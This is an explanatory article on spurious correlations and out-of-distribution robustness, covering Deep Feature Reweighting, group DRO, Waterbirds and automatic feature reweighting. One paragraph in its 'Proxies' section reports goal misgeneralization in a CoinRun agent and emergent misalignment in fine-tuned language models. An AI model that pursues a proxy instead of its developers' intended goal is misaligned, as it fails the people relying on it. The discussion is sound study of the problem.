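# Feature Diversity in Fine-Tuning and Last-Layer Retraining for Out-of-Distribution Robustness

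## What do fine-tuning and last-layer retraining change, and what counts as robustness?

Out-of-distribution robustness is the ability of a trained model to stay accurate on data that differ from its training data. These models are mostly neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each compute numbers from the output of the layer below. Developers usually start with a network pretrained on a large general collection, such as ImageNet (over a million labeled photographs), and train it further on a narrower task. The resulting network usually does well on new examples that resemble the narrower task's training data, but its accuracy can drop sharply on images from another hospital or camera, or with an unusual background.

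Out-of-distribution robustness is partly determined by which features a network's predictions depend on. A feature is a number that the network computes from its input, and a large pretrained network computes thousands of them. Full fine-tuning changes both the features and the weights that the final layer puts on them, while last-layer retraining changes only those weights.

### Two parts of a classifier, four ways to train them

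Write the classifier as

f(x) = w·Φ(x) = w₁Φ₁(x) + w₂Φ₂(x) + … + wₖΦₖ(x).

Here x is the input, and Φ(x) is the representation, the k features that the layers below the last one compute. The last layer, or head, is w, which has one weight per feature. In a two-class problem, the sign of f(x) gives the label. With more classes, each class has its own w, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network common in this research, k is 2,048.

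The standard way to set all these numbers is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which adjusts them step by step to make the average loss on the training examples as small as possible. The loss is a penalty for wrong or unsure answers. Four procedures differ in which part of the network they adjust and which values they start from.

| Procedure | Φ at the start | Does Φ change? | What happens to w |
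|---|---|---|---|
| ERM from scratch | random | yes | learned together with Φ |
| Full fine-tuning | pretrained | yes | new head, learned together with Φ |
| Linear probing | pretrained | no | new head, fitted on the task's training data |
| Last-layer retraining | already trained on the task | no | old head discarded, new one fitted on held-out data |

ERM from scratch and full fine-tuning minimize the same loss. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) note in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that the two methods differ only in their starting point. That matters because a large network can fit a training set perfectly in many ways, and the starting point influences which solution training reaches.

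Linear probing and last-layer retraining also use the same computation, usually logistic regression on frozen features. In linear probing, Φ comes from general pretraining alone, while in last-layer retraining it has already been trained on the task's own data, including any misleading patterns. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) defines last-layer retraining without restricting the composition of the held-out data, although Deep Feature Reweighting, the best-known variant, requires a balanced held-out set.

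The label "ERM" names a training objective but doesn't specify which layers are trained, so it can refer to different setups. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports an "ERM" baseline on bird photographs that starts from ImageNet weights and trains every layer, which is full fine-tuning in the table's terms. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), "ERM" is a head fitted on frozen features.

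### Three ways for the data to change

Training examples come from some distribution P_id. A model's in-distribution (ID) loss is its expected loss on fresh examples from that same distribution. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) loss is the expected loss on examples from a different one, P_ood:

L_id(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] for (x, y) drawn from P_id,
L_ood(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] for (x, y) drawn from P_ood.

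Kumar and colleagues report a typical gap in accuracy. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, correctly classifies 98% of CIFAR-10's test images but 82% of the images in STL, a similar dataset from another source.

"Out-of-distribution" covers any difference between the training and test distributions, so researchers use it for situations that have little else in common. In one such situation, a spurious correlation breaks. A spurious feature goes with the label in training but need not do so elsewhere, unlike a core feature, which reflects what the label is about. Kirichenko and colleagues cite networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens particular to each hospital. When such a correlation breaks, the model can fail even on inputs whose features are all familiar, because those features appear in new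 combinations.

Generalizing to a new domain with the same labels is a different problem. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assigns every data point to a domain, such as a hospital or a wildlife camera, and calls the problem domain generalization when no test domain appears in the training data. In its Camelyon17 task, a model trains on tissue slides from some hospitals and must find tumors in slides from another. The inputs look different in the new domain, and the usual measure is average accuracy there.

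Transfer to a new task changes the labels. Φ carries over, but the old w scores the wrong classes, so a new one has to be fit on labeled examples of the new task. Transfer need not involve a gap between the new task's training and test data, although Kumar and colleagues transfer a pretrained network to a task and then test it on a shifted version of that task.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, put numbers on the difference between a broken correlation and a new domain. Take the features z that do not determine the label, with density p(z) in the training data and q(z) in the test data. Let S be the values of z that occur in only one of the two datasets, and T the values that occur in both. Then

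diversity shift: D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz,
correlation shift: D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

D_div and D_cor both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the background matches the class in 95% of training images but only 50% of test images. Both backgrounds occur in both datasets, so D_div is 0, while D_cor is 0.45. Test slides from a hospital with a stain that appears in no training slide would increase D_div instead.

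Ye and colleagues estimated both quantities for existing benchmarks and found that most benchmarks show mainly one kind of shift. They then compared ERM with 15 algorithms from the robustness literature, most of which beat ERM on at most one kind of shift. This is a good reason not to assume that a result from one setting holds in another without new evidence.

Some datasets are hard to classify as one kind of shift or the other. In the satellite image benchmark FMoW, the test images come from later years than the training images (a new domain) but from the same regions in different proportions. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) therefore scores models by their accuracy in the later years on the region where they do worst. Ye and colleagues measured a noticeable correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a re-collected version that looks practically the same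 to a person.

### Groups, worst-group accuracy and Waterbirds

Waterbirds is the standard test of a broken correlation. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The label is landbird or waterbird, and the spurious attribute is a land or water background. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. A group is one combination of label and attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups.

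| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,225 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,225 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |

These counts follow Hill and colleagues. Kirichenko and colleagues assign the same four numbers to the groups in reverse order, which gives waterbirds on water 3,498 images. That looks like a mistake, because Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, state that the smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 images.

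Average accuracy hides the failure that Waterbirds exists to expose. A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%, and get every mismatched image wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, would be 0%. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned by ERM averaged 97.3% on test data and scored 60.0% on its worst group. (For the average they weight the groups by their share of the training data, because the test set has as many mismatched backgrounds as matching ones.)

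That 60.0% figure dates from 2019 and depends heavily on the training recipe. In the same paper, ERM with a single pass over the data scored 6.7% on the worst group, and the best-tuned ERM model scored 63.7%. Kirichenko and colleagues got 74.9% in 2022. The gap remained in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, where ERM heads ranged from 20% to 84% across settings, while heads fitted with methods designed for robustness averaged 63% to 95%. Those ranges exclude 33 of 200 runs whose worst-group accuracy fell below a floor, so they somewhat overstate performance. Because baselines vary this much, an improvement is only meaningful against a baseline from the same experiment.

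Waterbirds also has class imbalance on top of its spurious correlation, since 77% of the training images show landbirds. A method can therefore score higher on Waterbirds partly by handling the rarer class better. *Change is Hard* (2023) distinguishes spurious correlation from class imbalance, attribute imbalance and attributes that are missing from training.

A method that improves robustness on one benchmark can do worse than plain ERM on another. Group DRO trains a model to minimize the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues used it to raise worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4%. On Terra Incognita, where the test photographs come from wildlife cameras at new locations, Ye and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 36.8% for group DRO and 42.6% for plain ERM.

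### Same features, different weights

A toy version of Waterbirds has two features. The core feature c is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the spurious feature s is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background, so Φ(x) = (c, s). The head on top of these features predicts "waterbird" when its score is positive. We can choose a head that relies more on the background, with weights (1, 2), or one that relies more on the bird, with weights (2, 0.5).

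| Image | c | s | Score with (1, 2) | Score with (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +1 | +1 | +3 | +2.5 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 | −3 | −2.5 |
| Waterbird on land | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1.5 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1.5 |

The two heads agree whenever c = s. For a waterbird on land, the background-heavy head outputs −1, which is wrong, and the bird-heavy head outputs +1.5, which is right. The heads use the same features with different weights, yet worst-group accuracy is 0% for the background-heavy head and 100% for the bird-heavy one.

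Training data may not favor the better head. If c = s in every training image, the score is (w₁ + w₂)c, so the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. The usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))) with y = ±1, is then lower for the background-heavy head (0.049 per image, against 0.079 for the better head) because its weights have a larger sum. If 5% of the images are replaced with mismatched ones, the background-heavy head has the higher loss, 0.112 against 0.085.

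So a few counterexamples are enough in the toy model. Real networks benefit less from them, because a large network can memorize rare training images without learning anything general from them. The ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but misclassified 40% of the test images in its worst group.

### Proxies, and two hypotheses

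The same ambiguity concerns AI safety researchers, because the feature a developer intends and a proxy for it often fit the training data equally well. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) calls this a recurring theme of the field. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the experimenters moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Move right" and "move to the coin" had always coincided in training, just as s and c always agree in a dataset without mismatched images.

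*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and also reported a fix. Agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them wherever they were placed. This works when a developer knows which proxy to break, but the list of candidate proxies for a language model is open-ended. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) places goal misgeneralization alongside the finding that fine-tuning on one narrow domain can make a language model misbehave broadly. Scale had not removed the problem in image models by June 2025, when the best large vision-language model in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) scored 37.9% on a benchmark of spurious correlations.

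If nobody can list the proxies in advance, it matters more which features the representation contains, and there are two hypotheses to test. The first is that Φ often already contains the needed features and the errors come from w. *HSFM* (2026) gives this as its reason for freezing Φ and adjusting only the head. If the hypothesis is right, changing w alone should recover most of the lost accuracy. If the toy network had computed s but not c, no choice of w could have corrected its errors on the mismatched images.

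The other hypothesis is that keeping more features, even ones that look redundant, helps when the data change. Suppose the toy example has a third feature r, for beak shape, that equals c on every training image. Once the model has c, r adds nothing to training accuracy, so ERM gives the model no incentive to keep it. But if c depends on plumage, and the test photographs come from a dim forest where plumage is hard to see, the model may need r to classify the birds correctly. Waterbirds alone cannot settle whether the hypothesis holds, because its test birds come from the same photo collection as its training birds. New domains and new tasks are a stronger test.

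## Do networks already hold the features they ignore, and can a new last layer use them?

Last-layer retraining can only help if the representation contains the features the old last layer neglected. In 2020, two research teams reported that networks often neglect a useful feature when an easier one is available, which gave reason to doubt that the representation contains such features.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a dataset called MNIST-CIFAR for *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each image has a handwritten digit from MNIST in the top half and a CIFAR-10 photograph in the bottom half. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. Either half is enough to identify the class, but the digits are much easier to tell apart.

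To find out which half of the image a trained network used, the researchers replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while replacing the photographs had essentially no effect. The result was the same for all four network designs they tried. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

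The bias can even lower accuracy on in-distribution data. Shah and colleagues built a synthetic dataset with one simple feature that could predict the label 95% of the time and several complex features that could predict it perfectly. A feature counts as simple here if a decision boundary with few straight pieces can separate the classes. Networks trained on all the features relied only on the simple one and scored about 95% on test data. The same networks reached 100% when the simple feature was removed. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that a small two-layer image network quickly learns the spurious feature, while its response to the core feature barely grows from its random starting level.

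These experiments measure which features the output depends on, so they would miss any feature that the network computes but gives almost no weight. To look for such features, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, froze the network and fitted a linear classifier on the output of an internal layer to predict a property such as shape or color. Researchers call this method decoding or linear probing.

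Hermann and Lampinen found that when color and shape both predicted the label perfectly, color was almost perfectly decodable and shape much less so. In some layers, shape was even harder to decode than from an untrained network with random weights. In another experiment, a harder feature matched the label 90% of the time and an easier one 80%, but the network still relied more on the easier one. The harder feature was reliably decodable only when the network was using it. Many neglected features did remain partly decodable, which left open whether the remaining information was enough for a good classifier.

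### Taking the background away

Kirichenko and colleagues found in 2022 that, on Waterbirds, retraining the last layer was more than enough to make use of features the network had ignored. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 models on versions of the dataset in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of training images. They then tested each model on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain gray.

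| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Gray background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The model in the third row was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background, and it misclassified most such images in its worst group. When the background was removed, it classified birds almost as well as a model trained only on gray backgrounds. So it had features for recognizing birds, and its output depended on them, but the background affected its output more.

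Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for a whole image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the toy model w₁c + w₂s. They also reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious feature. When the two were perfectly correlated in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% with the birds removed, so the networks' reliance on spurious features is not specific to backgrounds.

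In the last row of the table, a model that had seen no backgrounds during fine-tuning also dropped to 75.2% on ordinary images, presumably because the backgrounds were unfamiliar. A gap between the two columns therefore doesn't prove that a model learned the shortcut. A bigger problem is that all four models started from ImageNet weights, so their bird features may come from pretraining and be weak evidence of what ERM learns from biased data.

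### Dominoes

To remove pretraining from the picture, Kirichenko and colleagues trained smaller networks from random weights on stacked images like those in MNIST-CIFAR. These datasets are known as Dominoes. The top half is always a zero or a one. The bottom half, which determines the label, is one of the following:

- a seven or a nine (MNIST-MNIST)
- a coat or a dress (MNIST-Fashion)
- a car or a truck (MNIST-CIFAR).

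The top half agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images, but in 50% of the test images.

With a perfect correlation, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets. The networks based every prediction on the top digit, as Shah and colleagues had found. To test what else the networks had learned, the researchers decoded the bottom half from the frozen features by fitting logistic regression on a held-out set in which all groups were equally common. They did this rather than black out the top half because a one has fewer white pixels than a zero, so the networks might treat an empty square as evidence for a one.

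At correlations of 95% and 99%, the decoded accuracy on all three datasets almost matched that of a network trained without the distracting top half. At 100% correlation, it was still high on MNIST-MNIST and MNIST-Fashion. On MNIST-MNIST, replacing the original head with a new one raised accuracy from 0% to 99% using the same frozen features.

MNIST-CIFAR with a 100% correlation was the exception, where a new last layer failed. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the top digits alone, so that it never saw a bottom half, and then fitted a new last layer for the bottom-half task. It reached 92.5% accuracy on digits and 92.1% on clothes, but only 61.4% on cars and trucks, where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained on the full MNIST-CIFAR images with a perfect correlation did about as well as the control, so they seem to have learned almost nothing about cars and trucks.

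The control also weakens the MNIST-Fashion result. At 100% correlation, decoding from the network trained on MNIST-Fashion worked no better than decoding from the digits-only network, so features for reading digits are apparently good enough to tell coats from dresses. Only the MNIST-MNIST result is clear evidence that a network can learn the core feature from perfectly confounded data.

A dataset of colored digits, with five classes and a different color for each, gives an intermediate result. When color matched the class in every training image, a small network trained from scratch scored 0% on its worst group, and a new last layer raised this to 77.3%. A network trained without any link between color and class scored 94.5%. The first network held much of the core feature, but some of it was missing or in a form that a linear head could not use.

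These results are compatible with those of Shah and colleagues, who tested only perfect correlations and looked only at the output. A few counterexamples change the representation a lot, even when they barely improve the predictions. MNIST-CIFAR without counterexamples remains a hard case, and researchers have since used it to test training methods meant to produce more diverse features.

### Deep Feature Reweighting, step by step

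Kirichenko and colleagues turned the decoding test into a repair method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). It works as follows.

1. Train the whole network on the training set with ordinary ERM. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the head and freeze everything else. Run a held-out set through the network, save the features, and rescale each one to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Balance the held-out set by keeping every example from the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others.
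4. Fit a new head by logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten different random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

For two classes, with y = ±1, step 4 chooses the weights w and an intercept b to minimize

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·Φ(xᵢ) + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

The second sum is the L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. Its strength λ is the only setting that DFR tunes. The researchers fitted heads with several values of λ on half of the held-out data, kept the value that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted on all the held-out data.

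Balancing the groups removes the reason to use the spurious feature. In the toy Waterbirds model, with all four groups equally common, the average loss without the penalty is

½ log(1 + e^(−(w₁ + w₂))) + ½ log(1 + e^(−(w₁ − w₂))).

For any fixed w₁, this is smallest at w₂ = 0. Putting weight on the background hurts more on the mismatched images than it helps on the matched ones.

The penalty matters because the balanced set is small. On Waterbirds it has about 500 images, while the ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so many different heads fit the images perfectly. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy there was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. Averaging three fits instead of using one raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 88.6% on CelebA, a benchmark of celebrity faces. The data should also be new to the network, since reusing training images for the new head lowered accuracy on CelebA by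 almost eight points.

### Results on four benchmarks

Kirichenko and colleagues tested DFR on Waterbirds and three other standard benchmarks. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and gender is the spurious attribute. Blond men make up 1% of the training images. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Words like "never" are the spurious feature, because about three quarters of the training pairs that contain one are contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims.

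The image models were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, and the text models were versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. The table compares ERM and DFR with group DRO, using the published group DRO scores.

| Benchmark | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: DFR | Worst group: group DRO | Mean: ERM | Mean: DFR | Mean: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
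| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 88.9% |

DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 9 to 41 points, but lowered mean accuracy by 4 to 5 points on three benchmarks and by less than one point on MultiNLI. The means are again weighted by each group's share of the training data, so they estimate accuracy when the spurious correlation still holds. The background is informative in that case, and a head that ignores it loses some accuracy. Whether DFR is worth using depends on where the model will be used.

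DFR and group DRO came out roughly level, with group DRO clearly ahead only on MultiNLI. Group DRO gets there by training the whole network to solve

min over θ of max over g of [L_g(θ) + C/√n_g],

where θ stands for all the network's weights, L_g is the average loss on group g, and n_g is the number of training examples in that group. In practice the algorithm trains on all groups at once, but gives more weight to those whose loss has been high. The term C/√n_g adds extra pressure on small groups. With C = 1 on Waterbirds, it adds 0.13 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.02 to the loss of the 3,498 landbirds on land.

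A large network can memorize those 56 images. Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced this version of group DRO, therefore combined it with either a strong penalty on large weights or early stopping.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and trying new settings means retraining the network. DFR needs group labels only for the held-out set, and fitting a new head takes minutes. However, DFR fits its weights on held-out examples that group DRO used only to choose settings, so the two methods did not learn from the same data.

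Kirichenko and colleagues ran an even stronger test of the features by removing the minority groups from the training data. ERM's worst-group accuracy fell to 31.9% on Waterbirds, 21.7% on CelebA and 8.4% on CivilComments. They then froze those networks and fitted new heads on balanced data that included the missing groups, which raised the scores to 89.9%, 89.0% and 66.5%. On these benchmarks, at least, a network can learn usable core features without seeing any examples from the groups where the shortcut fails.

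### How much comes from pretraining?

On Waterbirds, most of the feature quality comes from ImageNet pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by repeating the last-layer retraining experiment without pretraining, and also with ImageNet features that had never been fine-tuned on Waterbirds.

| Feature extractor | Waterbirds, worst group after DFR | CelebA, worst group after DFR |
|---|---|---|
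| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Pretrained only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Trained from scratch on the benchmark | 53.9% | 85.0% |

Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, which is too few to learn good bird features from scratch. CelebA is far larger, and the network learned most of what it needed from that biased data. CelebA is therefore much better evidence that ERM learns core features despite a spurious correlation.

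In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern with stronger networks. They tested a large ConvNeXt, a more modern image network, pretrained on ImageNet photographs that include many of the Waterbirds species. With a new last layer and no fine-tuning on Waterbirds, it scored 94.0% on the worst group. Fine-tuning it on Waterbirds before replacing the last layer raised the score to just 94.3%. They concluded that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of how well a method learns features, especially with large-scale pretraining.

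They also tested satellite images (FMOW) and chest X-rays, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Training on the target data improved the decoded scores on both for every model they tried. So pretraining doesn't fully explain the decoded scores, but a high DFR score on Waterbirds is weak evidence of what happened during fine-tuning.

### Does specialized training produce better features?

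Group DRO updates every layer, so its advantage over ERM could come from better features or from a better head. Izmailov and colleagues separated the two by using DFR to give both kinds of model a new head. If group DRO had learned better features, it should still have outperformed ERM after this change.

Across all six image and text datasets, none of the specialized methods beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had new heads. On Waterbirds, a new head raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90%. DFR did not improve the best group DRO models, which suggests that their heads were already close to optimal.

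The same explanation applies to some common training tricks. A penalty on large weights raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary CelebA models by up to about five points, but after DFR, the model trained with no penalty did best. The penalty had apparently changed how much the head relied on gender without improving the features for hair color.

The choice of network and pretraining mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on the satellite images and X-rays. On every dataset except the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after DFR rose almost linearly with in-distribution accuracy. Their best ConvNeXt models, trained with plain ERM and given new heads, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. The X-ray models were often hard to improve with DFR, perhaps because their heads already weighted the features well.

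I read this as evidence about one family of methods. Group DRO and similar methods change which examples count most during training, but they don't explicitly reward a network for computing additional features. Izmailov and colleagues left open whether methods that do so would produce better representations.

### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet models

Benchmarks like Waterbirds have a single known shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried DFR on two broader biases of ImageNet models, and the gains were smaller.

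The background test used nine broad ImageNet classes. The researchers fitted two heads on the same frozen ResNet-50, one on ordinary photographs and the other on a mixture of ordinary photographs and objects pasted onto random backgrounds. When the backgrounds of test images were changed, the ordinary head kept its prediction 87.5% of the time and the mixed head did so 93.1% of the time. When object and background came from different classes, the ordinary head predicted the background's class 14.8% of the time, compared with 11.7% for the mixed head. The mixed head was slightly less accurate on ordinary photographs, because backgrounds carry some information there.

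The texture test measures shape bias, which is how often a model classifies by shape when an image's shape and texture conflict, as in the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People usually choose the shape, but an ordinary ResNet-50 does so only 21.4% of the time. Researchers can teach a model to use shape by training it on Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which an algorithm has replaced the original textures. The table compares training only a new last layer with training the full network.

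| What changes | Training images | Shape bias | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | Ordinary | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| Last layer only | Stylized | 34.0% | 65.1% | 36.7% |
| Full network | Stylized | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% |
| Last layer only | Both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 40.7% |
| Full network | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |

Training a new head on stylized images raised the ordinary network's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, so the network already had shape features that its old head underused. Full training on the same images gave a shape bias of 81.4%. The ordinary network's features apparently lacked much of what a strongly shape-based classifier needs, or at least a linear head could not use it.

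More shape bias is not always better, since the model with 81.4% had the lowest accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The two models trained on both kinds of image give a more informative comparison for robustness because they are close in shape bias and almost equal in ImageNet accuracy. On images corrupted by effects such as noise and blur, the full network gained 5.9 points over the ordinary model, while the new head gained 0.9. In this comparison, changing the features improved robustness more than reweighting them did.

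### Where the method stands in 2026

Kirichenko and colleagues cite the 2023 benchmark study *Change is Hard*, in which DFR had the best average performance on spurious-correlation benchmarks with unknown spurious attributes. DFR is still a common baseline. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) describes it as simple and effective, but less effective when a single feature mixes core and spurious information, because no weight on that feature can keep one and drop the other.

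A more practical limit is the supply of counterexamples. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared DFR, group DRO and three methods that use explainable AI tools to inspect and correct a model's decisions. To get closer to conditions in medicine, where data are scarce and biased, they used 800 training and 200 validation images for most of their datasets, with a spurious correlation of 98% in at least one class. The smallest groups each had eight training and two validation images. The networks were ResNet-18s trained from scratch, so pretraining could not supply the core features.

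The methods based on explainable AI generally did better than DFR and group DRO. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent. It edits an image until the model's prediction changes, and then a teacher, either a human expert or an unbiased model, checks whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. This creates counterexamples where the dataset has almost none, but the teacher also gives the method information that DFR lacks.

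The result is consistent with the earlier successes. Delzer and Bender accept that DFR and group DRO work well with enough labeled examples, and they deliberately chose a harder setting. DFR is especially vulnerable in this setting because the smallest group determines the size of the balanced set. With two validation images in that group, a balanced validation set has eight images in total, and DFR must use them to fit a head with 512 weights per class. Tuning is also hard, because accuracy on a group of two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

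## Does last-layer retraining need group labels, and where does its gain come from?

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) needs a group-balanced held-out set, and building one requires labeling each example's spurious attribute as well as its class. This was easy for Waterbirds, because its makers chose every background. In most real datasets, nobody knows in advance which attribute is spurious. Labeling it can also be expensive, or intrusive if the attribute is something like religion.

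Since 2023, researchers have found ways to get much of DFR's gain with fewer group labels. Some of these methods seemed to work even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data, which was hard to explain.

### Balancing classes instead of groups

The simplest substitute is to balance the held-out set by class, which requires only class labels. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) compares this with DFR and with retraining on unbalanced held-out data. The table gives the paper's worst-group accuracies and the smallest group's share of the held-out data, which is calculated from the paper's group counts.

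| Benchmark | Smallest group's share | Share after class balancing | Unbalanced | Class-balanced | Group-balanced (DFR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11.1% | 25.0% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CivilComments | 4.7% | 18.6% | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 3.0% | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 0.7% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

Class balancing performs nearly as well as DFR when it also nearly balances the groups. In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so balancing the classes balances the groups exactly. In CelebA, only 182 of the 3,056 blond people in the validation set are men, so blond men remain rare even when blond people make up half the data. MultiNLI's three classes are already equally common, so class balancing changes almost nothing.

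LaBonte and colleagues also measured how many minority examples are needed to retrain the head. They started from a group-balanced set and replaced part of the worst group with other examples of the same class. On CelebA, for example, the full set had 92 images per group, and the set with a quarter of the worst-group data had 23 blond men and 161 blond women. Averaged over the four benchmarks, retraining with a quarter of the worst-group data produced 67% of the full set's improvement over ERM.

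The toy model of Waterbirds shows why a few counterexamples can greatly reduce reliance on the background. With the weight on the bird fixed at 2, the background weight that minimizes the average logistic loss is 1.75 when 5% of the images are mismatched, 0.63 when 25% are, and 0 when half are. Most of the reduction comes well before the groups are balanced.

For the most surprising result in the 2023 paper, LaBonte and colleagues split an ordinary dataset at random, trained the whole network on 95% of it, and retrained the head on the other 5%, balancing classes in both stages. Without extra data, this beat class-balanced ERM on the full dataset on every benchmark except MultiNLI, by up to 17%. They used no group labels, even to choose settings, and called the result a "free lunch". They could not explain the gain, since both parts of the split had the same group imbalance.

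### Using the first model's mistakes

A model that relies on a shortcut makes most of its mistakes where the shortcut fails, so its mistakes can help locate the minority groups. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), which Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, uses this idea. It trains a network by ERM on 80% of the training set, and then runs the remaining 20% through it. Each of these held-out examples gets the weight

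μᵢ = β_y exp(−γpᵢ) / Σⱼ β_yⱼ exp(−γpⱼ).

Here pᵢ is the probability that the first model assigns to the correct class, and β_y is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class. The setting γ controls how much extra weight badly predicted examples get. At γ = 0, AFR reduces to class balancing.

If γ = 4 and the first model gives the correct class a probability of 0.10 for a waterbird on land and 0.95 for a waterbird on water, their weights are proportional to e^(−0.4) = 0.670 and e^(−3.8) = 0.022. The waterbird on land therefore counts about 30 times as much.

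A fifth of the Waterbirds training set has about 11 waterbirds on land and 211 on water. If every bird on land had one of these two probabilities and every bird on water had the other, the 11 on land would carry 61% of the weight for their class, although they make up 5% of its images. Real probabilities vary more. At γ = 4.4, Qiu and colleagues found that the four groups carried 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, which is fairly close to balanced.

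AFR then fits the new head by minimizing

Σᵢ μᵢ ℓᵢ(w) + λ‖w − w_ERM‖²,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The penalty keeps the new head close to the old one, so that a handful of heavily weighted examples cannot ruin accuracy on the majority groups. With saved features, this step takes less than a minute.

The examples have to be new to the first model. A large network fits almost all its training images, so pᵢ would be close to 1 for nearly all of them and the weights would be nearly equal. Just Train Twice, an earlier method, avoids this by stopping the first model early, but then it has to train a second full network.

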